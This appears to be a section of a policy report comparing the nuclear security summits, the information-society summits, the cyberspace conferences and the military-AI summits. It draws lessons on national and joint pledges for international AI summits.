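In an essay in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), Laura Holgate, the American sherpa, recalls how the organisers chose the guests. Almost 200 leaders would have been too many to make progress, so the Americans picked a smaller group of countries from different regions and with different views on nuclear weapons and energy. They hoped the rest of the world would accept what such a mixed group agreed, but some of the countries left out resented being excluded.

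Even with 47 delegations, a ten-minute speech from each would have taken nearly eight hours. At The Hague and the second Washington summit, the organisers had the leaders work through an imagined emergency instead of listening to speeches all day.

### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit produced a communiqué that every government had to accept, so the texts were cautious. In 2016 the Americans wanted the leaders to declare that they could not delegate their responsibility for nuclear security. According to Tobey, the sentence that came out of the negotiations read, "We, as leaders, are conscious of our responsibility."

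The more useful promises were made outside the communiqué. Before the first summit, the White House encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action that their own country would take. No other government had to agree to it. Everyone expected the leaders to return for the next summit, two years later, and report what their countries had done.

Ukraine's house gift in 2010 was a promise to get rid of all its highly enriched uranium by the 2012 summit, and it did. That promise would score four out of four on the test used for the Seoul commitments, because it named a government, an action and a deadline, and its result could be checked. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, there was no bomb material left in Ukraine to worry about during the conflict.

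In Seoul, groups of countries began making joint promises called "gift baskets". *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) explains that any participant could start one and that the only real requirement was for other countries to join. Some had three signatories and others had 35. There were 13 gift baskets in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016.

This method keeps the most reluctant government from setting the limit for everyone. In the earlier example, five governments would accept texts of strength up to 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so a text for all five could be no stronger than 2. Three of them can also sign a second text at strength 5 as a gift basket, and the most willing can promise 9 by itself as a house gift.

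One gift basket came close to creating international rules. In 2014, 35 governments promised to write the guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, into their national regulations. The guidance is voluntary, but companies must follow it once it is part of those regulations. Jordan, China and India joined later.

The obvious weakness of gift baskets is that no country has to join them. By 2014 neither China nor India had signed one, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that many countries with large amounts of nuclear material were missing from the most important baskets.

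Tobey argues that national pledges suited nuclear security unusually well because a country that guards its uranium better than its neighbours loses nothing by it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country gains 3 by guarding its own material, gives up 1 to do so, and gains 2 if another country guards its material too. Unlike in an AI race, the country is then 2 better off for taking precautions, whatever the other country does.

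| | The other country guards its material | The other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 4 | 2 |
| Do not guard | 2 | 0 |

Guarding uranium is better by 2 points whatever the other country does, so a promise to guard it needs no inspections or penalties. The promise to test AI models needed both because, in the earlier table, each government did better by breaking it.

A summit seems to have been needed because governments had neglected the projects. Many were ready in 2010 but had been waiting for final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. Once a leader was going to Washington, officials had a deadline. Gary Samore, who ran the summits during Obama's first term, told Tobey that leaders wanted "some tangible achievements to display".

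### What the pledges delivered

Governments fulfilled most of their pledges, although no two sources count them in the same way. The Arms Control Association counts 67 measures from 30 countries for the first summit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that governments had completed roughly 60% of their pledges after a year. By the Seoul summit, the share was about 80% according to the Arms Control Association and more than 90% according to Cann and colleagues.

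The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counts more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits, over three-quarters of them implemented, and nearly 90 new ones in 2016. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 across the whole series, or about 18 per country. Their count may be higher because they split the pledges more finely or counted each country's part in a gift basket separately.

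These figures come largely from governments' own reports. At a planning meeting for the Seoul summit, governments rejected a standard form for progress reports, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. But more than 90% of them submitted reports in 2012 and 2014, probably because it would have been awkward to arrive without one.

Some of the results are physical and harder to exaggerate. In 2014 Japan and the United States promised to remove more than 500 kilograms of weapons-usable material from Japan, and they announced at the 2016 summit that they had finished, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security*. The number of countries with such material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, by the count of Cann and colleagues. (Admirers of the summits often quote a fall from more than 50 countries to 22, but this includes countries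 that had cleared out their material before Obama took office.)

The summits also helped to bring a binding treaty into force. In 2005 governments had agreed to extend a convention on protecting nuclear material in international transport to cover material in storage and use, but too few had ratified the change for it to take effect. Of the 35 summit participants that had not ratified it by the first summit, 26 did so over the next six years, compared with 30 of the well over 100 eligible countries outside the summits. This comparison slightly overstates the summits' effect, because the organisers tended to invite countries with nuclear material, which had more reason to ratify. Three-quarters is still a high rate, however, and the treaty took effect in May 2016.

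The treaty is weak in some respects. It requires countries to set national rules for nuclear security but does not specify how secure the material should be. It also leaves out military stocks, which make up about 83% of the world's weapons-usable material.

The summits probably did more to speed up planned work than to start new work. American programmes had already upgraded security at 148 Russian sites by the end of 2008. Tobey notes that the number of reactors converted to safer fuel fell from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the five years after, partly because the remaining ones were technically harder. Faster work is useful when the danger is theft, but a completion rate of 80% or 90% is less impressive if much of the work was already planned.

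### Russia's absence and the end of the series

Russia sent its president to the first summit, its foreign minister to the third and nobody to the fourth. No other country's absence could have mattered more, because Russia has the world's largest stockpile of nuclear material.

Russia was the only one of the 53 countries in the summit series to skip a planning meeting in October 2014 (Reif and Horner, 2014, *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*). Its foreign ministry objected that previous hosts had a privileged role in drafting the documents, and that small working groups were writing guidelines for bodies such as the UN and the IAEA. It added that governments had kept most of their promises, so the summits had "nearly exhausted their agenda".

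Russia had also annexed Crimea that March, and the United States had imposed sanctions. A diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans Nuclear Summit Boycott* said the "changed political atmosphere" had added to Moscow's existing doubts. Kenneth Luongo, a former American energy official, dated the decline in cooperation to 2013, before the annexation. Tobey also mentions Obama's poor relationship with Vladimir Putin. The summits were so closely tied to Obama that a leader who disliked him had a reason to stay away.

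The other 52 countries attended without Russia and produced more "gift baskets" (joint pledges by groups of countries) than ever. A summit series built on national pledges can survive the loss of a major power more easily than one that depends on a joint text, because the other countries' pledges still stand, although none of them could make pledges about Russian uranium.

The 2016 summit was planned as the last. Werner Bauwens, the Belgian sherpa, had attended four summits, each with a different Belgian leader, and described feeling like a tourist who has already seen the sights. Forty countries set up a contact group so that the sherpas could keep meeting, and the leaders approved five action plans for existing organisations, including the IAEA and Interpol.

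The events that followed are some of the best evidence that the leaders had mattered. When the IAEA held a meeting of ministers in December 2016, the Americans tried to get countries to keep bringing pledges. According to Holgate, they mostly failed, despite months of diplomacy. Two years after the last summit, she wrote, working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made".

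The IAEA also has about 170 members, compared with 53 countries at the summits, and the United States was a few weeks from a change of president. Holgate doubts that the larger membership was the main problem, because most of the governments arguing had been active in the summits.

### The internet summits in Geneva and Tunis

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. A month before the Geneva meeting, 56 leaders had said they would come, according to the UN Information Service Vienna (2003). ITU's *Geneva Phase* gives the final figure as nearly 50, including vice-presidents, so several must have dropped out. That was still a large turnout for a summit about telecommunications.

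Few of these leaders came from the richest countries. Of the G8 countries (the G7 plus Russia), only France sent its head of government to Geneva. John Marburger, the White House science director, led the American delegation. Michael Kratsios, who later held the same post, went to New Delhi in 2026.

The leaders spoke in a general debate, joined round tables and adopted a declaration and a plan of action, as the WSIS Executive Secretariat's *Report of the Geneva Phase of the World Summit* (2004) records. The plan set targets for 2015, such as connecting villages, schools and hospitals, but made no particular government responsible for them. Mobile networks spread so quickly over the next decade that it is hard to say what the summit contributed.

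The two main disputes were over money and control. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, wanted a Digital Solidarity Fund to help poor countries get connected. Rich governments preferred to use existing aid programmes. In Geneva they agreed only to study the matter, and Wade's supporters then set up the fund themselves, outside the UN. Governments at the Tunis summit welcomed the fund but left contributions voluntary.

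The argument about control concerned the internet's central directory, which ensures that each web address leads to one place. A Californian non-profit called ICANN managed it under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce. China, Brazil and others wanted governments to oversee it together, but the United States refused. Governments at the Geneva summit could not settle the dispute and asked the UN secretary-general to form a working group. Two years later, in Tunis, they created the Internet Governance Forum, where officials, companies and campaigners discuss the subject every year but make no binding decisions. The United States voluntarily gave up its role in 2016.

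This looks a lot like the situation with frontier AI. The United States already had what the other countries wanted a share of, so it could send an official and still get its way, and nearly 50 leaders could do little about it.

However, the follow-up has lasted longer than in any of the other cases. UN staff keep this kind of process going whether or not presidents are interested. The forum has met every year since 2006, and the General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of the whole process in December 2025.

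### The London conferences on cyberspace

The Global Conference on CyberSpace resembles the AI summits most closely. In 2011 Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, proposed an international meeting to discuss "rules of the road" for cyberspace, according to *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA. London hosted it that November, and conferences followed in Budapest (2012), Seoul (2013), The Hague (2015) and New Delhi (2017).

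As with the AI summits, Britain started the cyberspace conferences, other countries volunteered to host the later ones, and attendance grew. London had 700 delegates, according to the Internet Society's *Global Conference on Cyber Space (GCCS 2017)*, and New Delhi had close to 4,000, according to the hosts' figure in Kamel's *ICANN Participation in Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017). The gaps between conferences also grew, from 11 months to 12, then 18, then 31, and the AI summits have likewise moved further apart each time.

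The subject also drifted away from rules of conduct. By 2017 the official theme was a secure and inclusive cyberspace "for sustainable development".

The British Foreign Office ran the first of these conferences and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ran the fifth. Most of the senior guests were ministers. Narendra Modi opened the one in New Delhi, but there is no sign that other leaders came in large numbers. They had little reason to, because it ended with a chair's statement, which the host writes and nobody else has to sign. That left leaders with nothing to negotiate or announce. The EFF, an American digital rights group that attended, complained of many long speeches.

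The most durable result was a forum that the Dutch launched at the 2015 conference. Access Now's *A Policy Maker's Guide to the Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017* (2017) calls it the Global Forum of Cyber Experts. The forum helps countries improve their cybersecurity, and it outlived the conferences.

The series was in trouble before New Delhi. Mexico had agreed to host and then withdrew, and IDSA described the process as "moribund" until India stepped in. Global Partners Digital's *GCCS2017* (2017) noted that the conference also came soon after UN talks on the same subject had collapsed. A month after the conference, some participants met to discuss the future of the series. In its notice for that session, *Unpacking the Global Conference on CyberSpace 2017* (2017), the Internet Governance Forum warned that momentum "often dissipates after the event". No sixth conference seems to have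 taken place.

Nobody appears to have decided to end the series. Summit series without a permanent office need a government to volunteer as host each time, and they can end if none does. The AI summits are safer for now because governments have named hosts through 2028, but a named host can pull out, as Mexico did.

### Military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, began in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the Bletchley summit. Foreign and defence ministers attend, and the host asks their governments to endorse a non-binding text.

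| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsements | Over 50 | Over 60 | 35 on the day, later 45 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on military use of AI, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, counted 40 signatories, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. The list does not include the United States, China, India, Israel or Russia, so it lacks several of the countries most likely to use AI weapons.

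There are at least three explanations for the fall. Spain wanted to go further than earlier hosts and turn principles into what the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* called "effective and tangible measures". A government that was happy with general principles might refuse something more practical. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, thought governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over limiting their own military AI. Delegates told *Dawn* that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

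The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, only two weeks after refusing to endorse the one in A Coruña, Spain. The same governments were in office and the same quarrels were going on, so poor relations alone cannot explain the refusal. The New Delhi text was vague and mostly about spreading AI, while the A Coruña text had 20 principles on the use of AI in war, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The subject or the wording must have mattered, though the comparison can't show which.

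Nine months later, according to the US treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If that account is right, both governments object less to the idea than to accepting it at a conference in Spain. REAIM has no public record of what the signatories have done. RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit, and thinks that one would have to focus on more than outcome documents.

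### Comparing the four

| | Nuclear security | Information society | Cyberspace | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convened by | US president | UN | British foreign secretary | Dutch and South Korean governments |
| Leaders | 37 or 38 in 2010, from most major powers | Nearly 50 in Geneva, few from rich countries | Few besides hosts | Mostly ministers instead |
| Their task | Announce and report on national actions | Speak and adopt texts | Speak | None; ministers endorse a text |
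| Promised | Specific national actions | Shared targets for 2015 | Very little | Principles |
| Delivered | Most of the pledges | An annual forum and a voluntary fund | A body that shares expertise | No public record |
| Ending | Planned, in 2016 | UN reviews continue | Lapsed after 2017 | Uncertain |

Drawing many leaders evidently doesn't guarantee results. Geneva had more than Washington, counting vice-presidents, but put off settling both of its main disputes. Results seem to have depended more on what the leaders had the power to promise. A president can order a reactor closed at home, but only George W. Bush could have given up American oversight of ICANN, and he didn't attend the Geneva summit.

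Who convened the summit probably mattered too, but there is only one case of an American president calling one, and Obama was unusually popular at the time. He also had an urgent problem and a ready list of projects that other governments could finish quickly. Tobey doubts these conditions will coincide again.

South Korea and the Netherlands each hosted a nuclear summit, and every country in the series came. A middle-sized country can evidently get full attendance if the American president is behind the project and attends. Britain, France and India, by contrast, had to invite him to AI summits that were their own projects.

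Four cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed. The series differ in their convener, their subject, what a country would lose by acting alone, the rank of the expected guests and the organisation available to carry on the work, and no two differ in only one of these. The nuclear summits had nearly every advantage at once, so their success fits almost any theory. We also don't know about proposed summits that nobody attended.

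Changes within one series of summits are better evidence, because fewer other things differ. Russia's departure shows that a country may leave when relations break down, even if it shares an interest with the others. The meeting of ministers at the IAEA suggests that countries stop making pledges when leaders stop asking for them.

The pledge method has already spread. Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, each country writes its own contribution and reports on it, and in the Global Health Security Agenda, groups of countries work on "action packages", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts*. Climate is the harder test of the method because a country that cuts emissions alone may put its industries at a disadvantage. In 2016, Cann and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the result.

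The AI companies' promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks resembled a gift basket, the joint pledge that groups of countries made at the nuclear security summits. Governments could also bring house gifts, or individual pledges, that would not set them back much in the race with other countries. A leader could come to Geneva in 2027 with money for a testing institute, a date for a law on reporting incidents, or a plan to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks, and report on it at the next summit. But a government will not pledge to hold back its best models while a rival carries on, because it would lose out by making that promise alone.
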